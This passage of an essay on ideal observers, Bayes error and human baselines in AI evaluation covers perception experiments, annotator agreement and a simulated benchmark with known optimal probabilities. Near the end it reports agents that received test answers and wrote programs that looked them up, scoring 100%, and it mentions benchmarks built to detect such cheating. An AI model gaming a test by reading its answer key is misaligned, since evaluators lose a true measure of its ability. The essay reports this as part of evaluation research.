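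Repeated trials can also help test whether people match probabilities, choosing each answer about as often as it is likely to be right. *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making* calculates that people who did this would seem to have much more internal noise on hard trials, because they would often answer differently when a trial was repeated. Practised observers did not show this increase, but results from less practised people varied too much to rule out every version of the theory. More recently, *Facial feature representations in visual working memory* combined repeated trials of a face memory task with an optimal classifier that measured how much information the images contained.

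A wrong prior moves the cut-off but does not change d'. An experimenter can detect it by changing how often each answer is right and measuring how far the cut-off moves. Suppose the lamp from the earlier example is set to high 80% of the time and d' is 1. An observer who assumes even odds is right 69% of the time, while one who uses the best cut-off is right 81% of the time. Moving the cut-off halfway to the best position raises accuracy from 69% to 79%. Small errors in the prior can therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, which gives an observer little reason to correct them.

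### Combining evidence well and still using little of it

Some experiments find people close to an optimum. In *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion* (2002), Marc Ernst and Martin Banks had people judge the height of a ridge by sight, by touch between finger and thumb, or by both. They measured how much each person's judgements varied with one sense alone, making the picture noisier in steps, and used these variances to calculate the best weight for each sense. People relied mostly on sight when the picture was clear and shifted towards touch as it became noisier, by about the predicted amount. Judgements using both senses were also about as precise as predicted.

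The calculation used each person's own precision in each sense, so it gives the own-evidence optimum. A person who uses only 5% of the information in each of two independent cues can reach that optimum and still have an overall efficiency of 5%.

Dubois and colleagues express this as a product. For n parts,

overall efficiency = efficiency for one part · n^(k − 1)

where k is 1 if people combine the parts perfectly and 0 if they do not combine them at all. (This k has nothing to do with the slope in the noise formula.) For Ernst and Banks's task they estimate k at 1. When people saw and heard the same word in noise, k was 0.76, so combining the two senses kept about 85% of the efficiency. For the letters within a printed word, k is only about 0.1, which for five letters leaves 23%. People are therefore good at combining the sight and sound of a word that they recognise at about 1% efficiency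 in either sense.

A survey of 23 papers by Dubois and colleagues suggests that people combine cues well when they perceive the cues as belonging to one object. The average k was 0.89 in those cases and 0.37 when the cues seemed to belong to different objects. But most of the papers did not report what participants perceived, so Dubois and colleagues often had to guess which group a case belonged to.

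Visual search is another task on which people look nearly optimal. In *Optimal eye movement strategies in visual search*, Jiri Najemnik and Wilson Geisler (2005) asked people to find a small striped target hidden in noise. The researchers measured how visible the target was at different distances from the centre of gaze and gave their ideal searcher the same limits. After each glance, the ideal searcher updated the probability of every possible location and looked next where it had the best chance of finding the target. People needed about as few glances as the ideal searcher, even though they were poor at combining information from one glance to the next. Simulations showed that this did little harm because perfect memory for earlier glances hardly helps in this task. Most of the benefit comes from making good use of the information in each glance.

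### Beliefs that change too little

In these experiments, the loss could occur in the eye or ear. A task with coloured chips avoids that problem because everyone can see the evidence clearly. Lawrence Phillips and Ward Edwards (1966) used it in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*. In a version that Edwards later made famous, one bag contains 70% red chips and the other 70% blue. Someone picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, putting each one back, and eight are red. Each red chip favours the mostly red bag by seven to three, and each blue chip cancels one red. The four remaining reds give odds of (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, which is a 97% probability that the bag is the mostly red one. People typically answer between 70% and 80%, though 70% would be correct if red chips outnumbered blue by only one.

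Psychologists call this conservatism. People may underestimate how much evidence each chip provides, combine the chips badly, or dislike giving extreme numbers. Phillips and Edwards found that people came closer to the right answer when they gave odds instead of probabilities, which suggests that some of the gap is due to how people report their beliefs.

A person who says 75% still picks the right bag, so the error doesn't lower their accuracy, but it adds about 0.26 bits of avoidable log loss. It would also lead someone who wants to be 90% sure before answering to abstain, even though the evidence supports an answer with 97% probability.

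### The dispute over optimality

In *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison (2018) reviewed a large body of evidence against the common claim that human perception is optimal. They list eight kinds of failure, including badly placed cut-offs, a poor balance between speed and accuracy, misplaced confidence and wrong weights for cues. They also object that claims of optimality are too flexible, because when people's answers do not fit an ideal observer, a researcher can often change the assumed prior, noise or payoff until the answers fit. They want the field to stop asking whether behaviour is optimal and instead build detailed models that predict behaviour across many tasks.

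The journal printed replies alongside the article. Claire Chambers and Konrad Kording argued that optimal models are useful and that outright claims of optimality are less common than the article implies. Rani Moran and Konstantinos Tsetsos objected to the benchmark because the standard calculation puts all the noise in the senses. The brain adds more noise while it decides, and a rule that is best without this late noise may not be best with it. Christopher Summerfield and Vickie Li similarly suggested that some apparent errors could be sensible ways to use limited brain capacity. Valentin Wyart proposed using the consistency of people's decisions to separate systematic errors from random ones, much as the repeated-trial method does.

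Moran and Tsetsos make a good case about what is best for a brain, but their argument doesn't change Bayes accuracy, which depends only on the task and the input. Rahnev and Denison's complaint about flexibility is strongest when researchers infer the prior or the noise from the answers they want to explain. It is weaker against Tjan and colleagues, who created the images and the noise themselves and could calculate the optimum without looking at anyone's answers.

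### Saying "I don't know"

Most of these experiments force people to answer, but *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) let them decline. Its five experiments, with 3,132 participants, used six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Some participants could get advice from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers chose knowing that it was nearly always wrong on these questions. Newer models often answered all but the hardest question correctly. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while declining cost nothing. The table shows how often people declined.

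| Experiment | No AI, no payment | AI, no payment | No AI, payment | AI, payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | not tested | not tested |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | not tested | not tested |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

With AI advice available, people almost stopped saying "I don't know", and in Experiment 4 this happened even though the advice appeared without their asking. Across the experiments that varied payment, unpaid people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. Yet AI made them more confident. In Experiment 2, their average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

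Payment restored some of people's willingness to decline. The effect was too small to establish in Experiment 2, where the researchers explained the payments only once. In Experiment 3 they repeated the rule at every question, and people with AI declined 8% of the time when paid, compared with 2% when unpaid. Paid participants also asked for advice less often and gave more right answers. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken payment's effect on declining, but found no sign of this.

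Under these payments, an answer is worth giving only if it is more likely right than wrong. In Experiment 3, paid participants with AI got 16% of the questions right, declined 8%, and got the other 76% wrong, losing an average of 6 cents per question. Those without AI lost about half a cent per question, so both groups would have done better by declining every time.

An ideal observer that knew how unreliable the advice was could never do worse with it than without it, because it could ignore the advice. The participants did not know how unreliable it was. Those who usually find AI answers to be right may have had good reasons to follow the advice, but the wrong prior for these questions. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether people also stop declining to answer when the advice is mostly right, when answering would often be the better choice.

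Even without AI or payment, people declined to answer between 17% and 44% of questions across experiments, although every experiment used the same six questions. The lowest figure comes from the only experiment that asked for a confidence rating after each answer, and the researchers suspect that the rating encouraged people to guess.

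## When does human performance mislead as a reference, and when is it the right one?

The easiest way to test whether a degraded image still contains an answer is to show it to people, but the information may still be there even if they do no better than guessing. People can use so little of the information in an image that they are close to chance when an ideal observer would nearly always be right.

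In the earlier two-sample example, the ideal observer had a d' of 2 and was right 92% of the time. A person with 1% efficiency, the level people reach on words in noise, would have a d' of 0.2 and be right 56% of the time. About seven times in ten, an experimenter who collected 100 answers and used the usual 5% significance threshold would fail to distinguish this person from someone who was guessing.

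### A scale of distortions based on human accuracy

The scale of image distortions that Xu and colleagues built from human accuracy relies partly on this inference. They used existing data from people who had sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories. The data cover 65 conditions, each of which is one type of distortion at one strength, with four people per condition. Xu and colleagues converted each person's accuracy a to a logit, ln(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out accuracies that bunch together near 100%. They then gave each condition a score:

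score = (average logit in the condition − average logit on undistorted images) / standard deviation of the logits on undistorted images

On undistorted images, the average logit was 2.14 (about 89% accuracy), with a standard deviation of 0.28. A condition in which people were right half the time would therefore score about −7.6, and pure guessing among the 16 categories would score about −17.

Xu and colleagues divide their 65 conditions into four groups: reference, near, far and extreme. The extreme group contains the 11 conditions in which people did no better than chance. They leave this group out when they compare models with people, which is sensible, since comparing two observers who are both guessing can't show whether they see alike. But the data don't establish their conclusion that these images lack enough information for recognition.

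Human success shows that information about the answer is present, because nobody can reliably beat chance without it. Human accuracy in the 54 conditions therefore sets a lower limit on Bayes accuracy, but in the other 11 it sets no limit above chance. People may have done better than guessing in some of those 11. One had an adjusted p-value of 0.04, which would have counted as better than chance under the common 0.05 threshold.

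Xu and colleagues also point out that people in the extreme group rarely chose the same wrong category. If the images had contained a misleading clue that people could see, their mistakes would probably have matched more often. This is useful evidence about what people see, but people share the same kind of visual system and could all miss the same clue. In the filtered-face experiment described earlier, for example, the ideal observer could identify faces in bands of detail where people failed.

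If a classifier beat chance on new images from one of the 11 conditions, those images would have to contain information about the category. The classifier would need training on images with the same distortion, because one trained only on clear photographs might fail even if the information were there. Even after such training, a failure would not show that the information was gone.

### Race and sex in medical images

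Medical images can contain information that experts don't know is there. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, a task radiologists widely believed was almost impossible. On chest X-rays from a dataset not used for training, the networks achieved an area under the curve (AUC) between 0.91 and 0.98. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient from a group than to a random patient outside it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

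They then degraded the X-rays. One filter removed coarse structure and left only fine detail, until the radiologists on the team could not tell that the picture was an X-ray. Networks trained on these filtered images still predicted race well. Noise and blurring reduced performance more, to AUCs of 0.74 to 0.80 for noisy images and 0.64 to 0.72 for blurred ones. Even with images of 4 by 4 pixels, predictions were better than chance. In most cases, one ninth of an image was nearly as useful as the whole.

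The evidence about people is weaker. *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* reports that radiologists perform at chance on this task, but Gichoya and colleagues' main article gives no measured accuracy for them. *RadDiff* (2026) says that clinicians have no training in the task, whereas the networks learned from tens of thousands of labelled images. Radiologists might improve somewhat with similar practice.

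Gichoya and colleagues could not find the feature that revealed race. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave 0.65 at most. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) describes later findings. In 2023, Burns and colleagues showed that race can be predicted just by counting the pixels of each shade of grey, without any anatomy. In 2024, Lotter found that technical settings, such as the position from which the X-ray was taken, contribute a lot. *RadDiff* likewise attributes most of the performance to causes other than biology. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that networks analysing heart scans relied mostly on regions outside the heart, including fat under the skin and image artefacts.

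So the networks may partly detect how a hospital takes its pictures. Those cues were in the images, although whether a tester should count them as available information is a separate question.

Sutariya and Petersen's own experiment shows that a model can miss this information too. They trained networks to diagnose diseases, froze the learned features, and tried to predict race from them, reaching an AUC of only about 0.64. The two studies selected their X-rays differently, so training doesn't explain the whole shortfall from Gichoya and colleagues' results. But a tester who judged the X-rays by what a diagnostic network extracts would probably underestimate how much information about race they contain.

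*Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin et al., 2017; journal version 2018) had already reported a similar surprise. Models trained on data from 284,335 patients predicted a patient's sex with an AUC of 0.97, smoking with an AUC of 0.71, and age to within 3.26 years. The researchers wrote that nobody had previously thought such factors were present or measurable in these images.

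These scores are also only lower limits on how well a model could do. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024) describes a later model for detecting high blood pressure that did better when given only a blood vessel map that software had extracted from the photograph. As with models that do better on denoised images, this suggests that the model was using the full photograph badly. The improved AUC was still only 0.65, and it does not show how much better another model could do.

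### Why agreement between annotators is not a ceiling

Many AI tests use labels from human annotators, and it is easy to assume that a model can't be more accurate than the annotators are consistent. Simple arithmetic shows why this is wrong. Suppose two people each read a yes-or-no answer correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

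agreement = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

Two people who are each right 80% of the time may agree with each other only 68% of the time. If a tester treats one person's answers as the truth, the other person scores 68%, and a model that is always right scores 80% even though its accuracy is 100%.

A model trained on such labels can also exceed 80% accuracy. If the mistakes are random, the correct label is still the most common one for each kind of input, and a model that sees enough examples can learn it. Even a simple majority vote of five such annotators is right 94% of the time.

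Agreement can also be higher than accuracy. If a blurred 3 on a medicine label looks like an 8 to every annotator, they will agree perfectly on the wrong digit.

Agreement does limit performance when the task is to predict people's answers, but the limit depends on whose answers they are. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, had panels of five professional designers compare AI-generated designs on nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony. The panels were unanimous on 17.3% of comparisons, split 4–1 on 36.1% and split 3–2 on 46.6%. The researchers give two ceilings for a model that predicts the panel's majority:

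0.741 = 0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.6

0.767 = 0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 1 + 0.466 × 0.5

The first is the chance that a randomly chosen designer voted with the panel's majority. The second is the accuracy of a predictor that is always right on clear majorities and guesses on 3–2 splits.

Zhu and colleagues describe 0.741 as the accuracy of one designer against the majority of the other four, but their formula includes the designer's own vote in the majority. In a 3–2 split, removing that vote leaves a designer on the larger side facing a 2–2 tie, and one on the smaller side facing a 3–1 majority for the other image. If a tie counts as half a match, the average designer matches the other four only 60% of the time. The researchers' own small model, trained on the designers' choices, reached 61% accuracy, so it was much closer to a single designer's performance than 0.741 suggests, although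 the model's task of predicting the majority of all five is slightly easier.

The 0.767 isn't a firm limit either, because a good predictor could do better than chance on 3–2 splits. If 70% of all designers would prefer image A to image B, then when a panel of five splits 3–2, the majority favours A 70% of the time. The table shows how the ceiling for this pair depends on what the model has to predict.

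| Target | Accuracy of a random designer | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One other designer's choice | 58% | 70% |
| The majority choice of five other designers | 63% | 84% |
| The choice most designers would make | 70% | 100% |

The best strategy in every row is to choose A. The ceilings differ because a single designer's choice is harder to predict than the majority choice of a panel or of the whole profession. In each row, the random designer scores well below the ceiling.

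### How researchers collect human baselines

The human figures discussed so far are accurate but misinterpreted, whereas many others are inaccurate. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, cite a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues that found widespread faults in human baselines for AI tests. Researchers often recruited small groups of easy-to-find people, gave people and models different test questions, or reported no margin of error.

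Such choices can determine whether a model counts as better than people. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, propose comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The people would get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system, and its score would be the percentage of people it beats. Romero and colleagues would compare models with the whole world's population. They define the difficulty of a question as

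level = −log_B(share of the world's population that would answer correctly)

With B set to 10, a question that one person in a hundred could answer is at level 2. Nobody has tested a sample of the whole world, so a language model is used to adjust results from existing samples for differences in age, education and language. The scale therefore depends on how well the model can predict the performance of untested people.

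Both groups want to compare AI with human ability, and the choice between these populations matters for that comparison. Burnell and colleagues have a good reason to make it, since a system that matches people across all their mental abilities could do a very wide range of work. But even with a better sample, human failure would not show that the information is missing. A blurred sign is readable if even one person in ten thousand can read it, but it may also be readable if nobody can.

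Human abstention is not a stable baseline either, as the film-question experiments described earlier showed.

### Tasks with no standard apart from people

The argument for a human reference is strong when a question has no answer independent of what people think. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that it is a mistake to score judgements of humour, social behaviour or moral permissibility against one fixed label. They gave 117 people questions from nine AI tests that use such labels. On average, participants agreed with the official label 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether remarks are supportive, agreement was 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

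One remark in that test was "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." The official label was "unsupportive", but people gave it an average rating of 69 on a scale where 100 is definitely supportive. A model that gave the official answer would be marked correct even though it disagreed with most people. Ying and colleagues therefore want tests to use the whole range of human answers, including how uncertain people are.

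Even when people should define the right answer, they may not be the best possible predictors of it. Suppose a tester removes the last line of a joke and asks how funny most readers would find the whole joke. The right answer comes from the ratings of people who read the full joke. The ideal observer makes the best possible prediction of those ratings from the shortened text. People who read only the shortened text also have to predict the ratings, and a model might predict them better.

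For moral questions, such a test measures what people judge to be permissible, which may differ from what is permissible.

Ying and colleagues accept that their argument does not cover every task. They distinguish "human-level" performance, which means doing as well as people, from "human-like" performance, which means showing similar errors and uncertainty. They say that copying human errors may even be counterproductive when a question has an objective answer, as in proving theorems or predicting protein structures.

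### Research that aims at human-likeness

For researchers who want a model of human vision, the usual measure is error consistency, which compares how often two observers are right or wrong on the same images with how often this would happen by chance:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two observers who are each right on 80% of images would both be right or both be wrong on 68% of them by chance. If they agree in this way on 84%, their error consistency is 0.5.

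Xu and colleagues' scale works well for this purpose. They found that a distortion's difficulty for people predicted the pattern of human errors much better than its type did. Comparing models at the same human difficulty therefore avoids mistaking a harder test for a difference in how models process images. Under mild distortions, convolutional networks, which build up an image from small patches, made more human-like errors than vision transformers, which relate all parts of an image to one another. Under severe distortions, the order was reversed. None of the 31 models came close to matching people's errors as consistently as people matched one another's.

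More recent models have matched the error consistency between people on one task. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models on four tasks, including recognising objects from filled-in silhouettes. On the silhouettes, 34 models were more accurate than people, but only four of those also matched the error consistency between people. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest consistency. The other 30 reached a median of 78% of the human figure. The test had only 80 silhouettes, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but accuracy was clearly a poor guide to human-likeness.

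The same result shows why human accuracy should not be treated as the upper limit on recognising a degraded image. Silhouettes lack the colour, texture and inner detail of a photograph, yet 34 models named the objects in them more accurately than people did. The silhouettes must therefore contain more information than people used.

In another recent experiment, people are the only available standard. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to images. They used an image generator to blend two categories, such as a lion and a golden retriever, and kept pictures on which two classifiers confidently disagreed. The pictures don't show real animals or vehicles, so there is no correct answer about what they depict.

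Sixty people tended to agree on which category fitted each picture better. On pictures designed to make a particular classifier disagree with another, that classifier matched people's choices about half the time, which is chance. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer at least 85% of the time. Seventeen other classifiers that weren't used to make the pictures matched people 67% of the time on average, while people matched one another 81% of the time. These figures show that the classifiers draw the boundaries between categories differently from people, but not that they missed information about a real object.

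### Users who need to predict a model's mistakes

A human reference could also matter for safety. Ying and colleagues argue that people can predict and work with a model more easily if it reasons and behaves as they do. Xu and colleagues add that human-like failures are more acceptable because they reflect familiar limits. For example, drivers know that fog makes pedestrians hard to see, so they may expect a driver-assistance system to fail only in fog. If it also fails in bright sunlight, they may not be ready to take over.

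*Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, which found that making an AI system as accurate as possible can make a person and the system perform worse together. Users may find the more accurate system harder to predict and so rely on it at the wrong times.

But a model's errors can be easy to predict without matching human errors. A model could warn the user whenever its probability of being right is low, or fail only under conditions that its developers have clearly described. Users are also less likely to notice a model's errors if they make the same ones themselves. Suppose a person and a model are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of questions. With an error consistency of 0.5, both are wrong on 12%. A user who checks the model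 only when it disagrees with them would miss three times as many shared mistakes in the second case.

Kulveit and colleagues propose testing people and AI together, which would show directly whether the benefit of familiar errors outweighs the harm of missing them. They would still test the AI system alone as a quick first check, and use real participants for systems close to release.

### Choosing a reference

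The right reference depends on what the tester wants to find out.

| Purpose | Suitable reference |
|---|---|
| Finding out whether a degraded input still contains the answer | Ideal observer |
| Finding out how much a model could improve on a factual question | Ideal observer |
| Testing judgements of humour or social behaviour | Answers from people who see the full input; if the model sees less, the best prediction of those answers |
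| Modelling human vision or simulating people | Human accuracy, errors and disagreement on the same inputs |
| Deciding whether a model can take over a job | Measured performance of the people who now do it |
| Deciding whether a model helps its users | Performance of users with the model, compared with their performance without it |

A tester may need to compare an AI with both humans and an ideal observer. A hospital choosing software to read blurred scans would want to know whether the software does better than the radiologists on duty, because that affects patients now. The developer would also want to know how far the software is from the optimum, because software that beats the radiologists could still miss tumours that are detectable in the scans.

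When nobody can calculate the best possible performance, human results can still reveal some failures. If most people can read the dose on a blurred label, a model's answer that the label is unreadable is wrong. If people can't read it, the tester needs another way to find out whether the image contains enough information to determine the dose.

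## How can the optimum be found?

A tester who builds a test from scratch can calculate the optimum exactly, because they set the probabilities themselves. The probabilities behind real photographs and documents are unknown, so the tester has to estimate the optimum or train the best available approximation of an ideal observer.

### Building a test with a known optimum

*ProbabilityBench* (October 2026) contains three simulated worlds. Two are the peer-review task and the search for a secret letter in a file name, both described earlier. In the third, a model reads a short memo about a company and predicts whether the company will default on its debts within a year. Dai and colleagues built all three using the same procedure.

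The researchers start with latent factors, the underlying facts of each case. In the credit-risk world, a company has a sector, a phase of the business cycle and eight further factors with three levels each, such as its cash buffer. The researchers choose the probability of each combination. There are 78,732 combinations, or 393,660 including a random adjustment R that no memo reveals.

A fixed rule then decides the outcome. The company defaults if

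cash generation + cash buffer + refinancing + R < debt service + principal due

The rule itself involves no chance, so two companies with the same factors and the same R always have the same outcome. All the uncertainty comes from what the memo leaves out. The low setting shows all eight factors, the medium setting hides the cash buffer, and the high setting also hides how much principal the company must soon repay. (The names of the settings refer to the Bayes error.)

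The probability of default is then a matter of adding up:

P(default | memo) = probability of all matching combinations that lead to default / probability of all matching combinations

One published memo from the high setting describes a healthcare company with strong cash generation, limited access to refinancing and a moderate debt burden during an economic contraction. Under the rule, the visible factors give the company 5.5 units of resources against 2 of obligations. The hidden cash buffer adds 1, 3 or 5 units of resources, and the hidden principal adds 1, 3 or 6 units of obligations. The table shows the chance of default for each combination, with the probability of each hidden level in brackets.

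| | Limited buffer (45%) | Moderate buffer (27%) | Substantial buffer (28%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little principal due (48%) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Moderate principal due (27%) | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Much principal due (25%) | 97% | 12% | 3% |

Weighting each cell's default risk by the cell's probability gives a 12.3% chance of default, the figure Dai and colleagues report for this memo. The ideal observer therefore answers "no default" and is right 87.7% of the time. Almost 90% of the risk comes from one cell, in which the company has a limited buffer and a lot of principal due.

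The same method shows how one paper's probability of acceptance in the peer-review world changes as the memo gets shorter. A published memo describes a theoretical paper with sound arguments and strong evidence but little novelty. Its score is 12.0, half a point above the cut-off, so only a negative adjustment can get it rejected. The probability of acceptance is 86%. If the memo left out novelty, the probability would rise to 93%, because most papers with otherwise identical memos are at least as novel, and many are more so. If it also left out technical validity, the probability would fall to 80%. Hiding a fact can thus make the ideal observer more confident about a particular case, but it can't increase the observer's accuracy over all cases.

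The next table shows how the Bayes error changes when Dai and colleagues turn the random adjustment off.

| Bayes error | All factors visible | One hidden | Two hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review without the adjustment | 0% | 7.5% | 9.2% |
| Peer review with the adjustment | 3.4% | 9.1% | 10.9% |
| Credit risk without the adjustment | 0% | 9.9% | 15.8% |
| Credit risk with the adjustment | 2.6% | 10.8% | 16.7% |

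The two sources of error overlap. In peer review, the adjustment causes 3.4 points of error when all factors are visible, but adds only 1.6 points when novelty is hidden, because some of the cases it affects were already uncertain.

Because language models read text, the researchers also had to make sure that the wording left the probabilities unchanged. The probabilities stay the same if a reader can recover every visible factor from the text and the text depends only on those factors. The fixed phrases described earlier meet the first condition. The template program meets the second because it never receives the outcome or the hidden factors. A language model that knew the outcomes and wrote freer prose could easily break the second condition, for instance by using slightly gloomier words for companies that later default.

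The drawback of this exactness is that the memos are formulaic. They contain the conclusion that cash generation is weak, which a real analyst would have to work out from the accounts.

### How models and agents did

Dai and colleagues tested eight generative models, which write text, and eight decision models, which return a probability directly. Each model saw 25 example memos with their outcomes and then judged 900 new memos per world at the medium setting. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average KL in peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two worlds.

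Both are expensive, at $2 per million input tokens, compared with 2 cents for Perplexity Decider, the cheapest model. More expensive models did not reliably give better probabilities. In fourteen cases, no rival was both cheaper and closer to the true probabilities, and ten of these were decision models.

More examples did not always help. In peer review, going from no examples to 50 reduced the avoidable log loss of Jev, a decision model, from 0.36 to 0.29 bits, but raised that of GPT-5.6 Luna, a generative model, from 0.29 to 0.59 bits. With 50 examples, Luna did worse than a model that ignored the memos and always reported the overall acceptance rate of 24.1%, which would lose only about 0.52 bits. Both models improved with examples in credit risk, and Luna's results varied a lot between samples, so the peer-review result may not carry over to other tasks.

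These losses should not all be attributed to bad reading, because the ideal observer knows the rules of the simulated world, while the models have to infer them from a few examples. Even 50 examples cover, on average, only about 3.8% of the cases in peer review and 1.0% in credit risk at the high setting, weighted by how often the cases occur. A model could read every memo perfectly and still fall short because it doesn't know how novelty and evidence combine into a decision. A tester could separate the two causes by giving the models the rules and measuring the remaining gap.

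The agents' prediction programs described earlier came from 54 trials. In half the trials, the agent received 50 labelled examples. In the other half, it also received the test answers and an instruction to maximise accuracy on those exact cases. The experiment therefore shows how cheating affects the scores, but not how often agents cheat unprompted.

In one credit-risk trial, the agent's program looked up each memo in the answer file and scored 100% against the recorded outcomes. Its expected accuracy was 96.1%, compared with a Bayes accuracy of 97.5% on the same memos. When the researchers removed the file, the program's score fell to 83.8%, and when they reversed the answers in the file, it fell to zero.

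Among companies with a 12.3% risk of default, a program that looks up the outcomes answers "default" 12.3% of the time, so its expected accuracy is 0.877² + 0.123² = 78%. Always answering "no default" would give 87.7%.

In peer review and credit risk, the methods without access to the test answers fell furthest short of Bayes accuracy at the low setting, where the memo shows every factor. A small Bayes error means that a high score is possible, but models may still be far from it.

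Other benchmarks build in a known ceiling without calculating a probability for every case. According to Dai and colleagues, CapBencher uses questions with several valid answers and randomly records one of them as correct. If every question had two valid answers, a model that hadn't seen the answer key could expect to score at most 50%. A score of 60% on 500 such questions would be more than four standard deviations above that, which would be strong evidence of a leak. CapCode applies randomness to the tests that check programs, while ImpossibleBench uses programming tasks whose tests contradict their instructions. These ceilings are good for detecting leaks and cheating, but they can't show how much information about the answer remains in a blurred image, because the uncertainty comes from the answer key, not the image.

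### Estimating the optimum from real data

With real data, the tester usually has one recorded answer per input and no list of probabilities. The tester can still try four methods of estimating the Bayes error.

| Method | What the tester needs | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | Many inputs with one recorded answer each | Neighbouring inputs have nearly the same answer probabilities |
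| Repeated labels | Many independent labels per input | People give each answer as often as it is right |
| Calibrated scores | A rough score and one recorded answer per input | A higher score always means a higher probability |
| Label entropy | Several independent labels per input | The labels reveal the true spread of answers |

**Nearest neighbours.** The tester finds the most similar case for each input and uses its recorded answer as the prediction. Suppose that two neighbouring cases each have a probability p of "yes". Their recorded answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than twice the Bayes error. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart used this fact in 1967 to derive limits for yes-or-no questions. If e is the error rate of the nearest-neighbour predictions, then with unlimited data

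(1 − √(1 − 2e)) / 2 ≤ Bayes error ≤ e

An error rate of 18%, for example, would put the Bayes error between 10% and 18%.

With limited data, the nearest case may not be very near, so its probabilities differ, which raises e and both limits. Dai and colleagues could measure this distortion because they knew the true Bayes error. They tried Cover and Hart's method and a version with five neighbours on the peer-review and credit-risk worlds. Even with 4,000 samples, the estimated intervals often lay entirely above the true Bayes error, especially at the low setting. The estimates improved only slowly as samples were added. Removing the irrelevant fields lowered the estimates at the low setting, but they were still too high.

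Overestimating the lowest achievable error makes a model's mistakes look unavoidable. The problem is likely to be worse for photographs, which have far more dimensions than the table of attributes behind a memo.

**Repeated human labels.** In 2023, Ishida and colleagues proposed a method for yes-or-no questions that doesn't need the inputs at all, which is useful when they are private medical records. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, explain and extend it. If ηᵢ is the probability of "yes" for input i, the estimate over n inputs is

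Bayes error ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ min(ηᵢ, 1 − ηᵢ)

In practice, the tester replaces ηᵢ with the share of annotators who answered "yes".

With few annotators, this estimate is too low on average. If the two answers to a question are equally likely, the Bayes error for that question is 50%. Three annotators all agree a quarter of the time, giving an estimate of 0%, and split two to one the rest of the time, giving 33%. The average estimate is therefore 25%, compared with about 44% for 50 annotators.

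Clear cases cause much less error, and Ushio and colleagues prove that this error shrinks faster as annotators are added. For one set of 10,000 images with about 50 labels each, they show that the average estimate is at most 0.28 percentage points too low. The limit from 2023 was 55.7 points, which is too loose to be useful in practice.

That guarantee covers only the error from having few annotators. The estimate can still be far too high if people are less certain than the input justifies, as happened with the same images. The task was to tell animals from vehicles in photographs shrunk to 32 pixels wide. The annotators saw the shrunken pictures, but the recorded answers were in effect based on the originals. The estimated Bayes error was higher than the 0.05% error rate of an actual neural network, which is impossible for a correct estimate if the network's score is sound. The annotators'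 doubts reflected what people can make out in tiny pictures, and the network could extract more information from them. A tester who collected repeated labels for blurred street signs would run the same risk.

**Calibrated scores.** Ushio and colleagues correct distorted probabilities with isotonic calibration, which sorts the cases by score and finds the probabilities that best fit the recorded answers without ever decreasing as the score rises. Suppose five cases, in order of score, have the answers no, yes, no, yes, yes. The second and third are in the wrong order, so the method gives both a probability of 0.5. The calibrated probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, and the estimated Bayes error is (0.5 + 0.5) / 5 = 20%. A real application needs many more cases. The guaranteed margin of error shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of cases, so halving it takes about eight times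 as many.

The scores may be badly overconfident or underconfident, as long as they rank the cases correctly. Calibration alone isn't enough. If half of all cases are "yes", a constant score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but implies a Bayes error of 50%, even if the inputs determine every answer. The method therefore overestimates the Bayes error when the scores omit information that the inputs contain. With few cases, it can also underestimate the error, because the fitted probabilities follow chance patterns in the answers.

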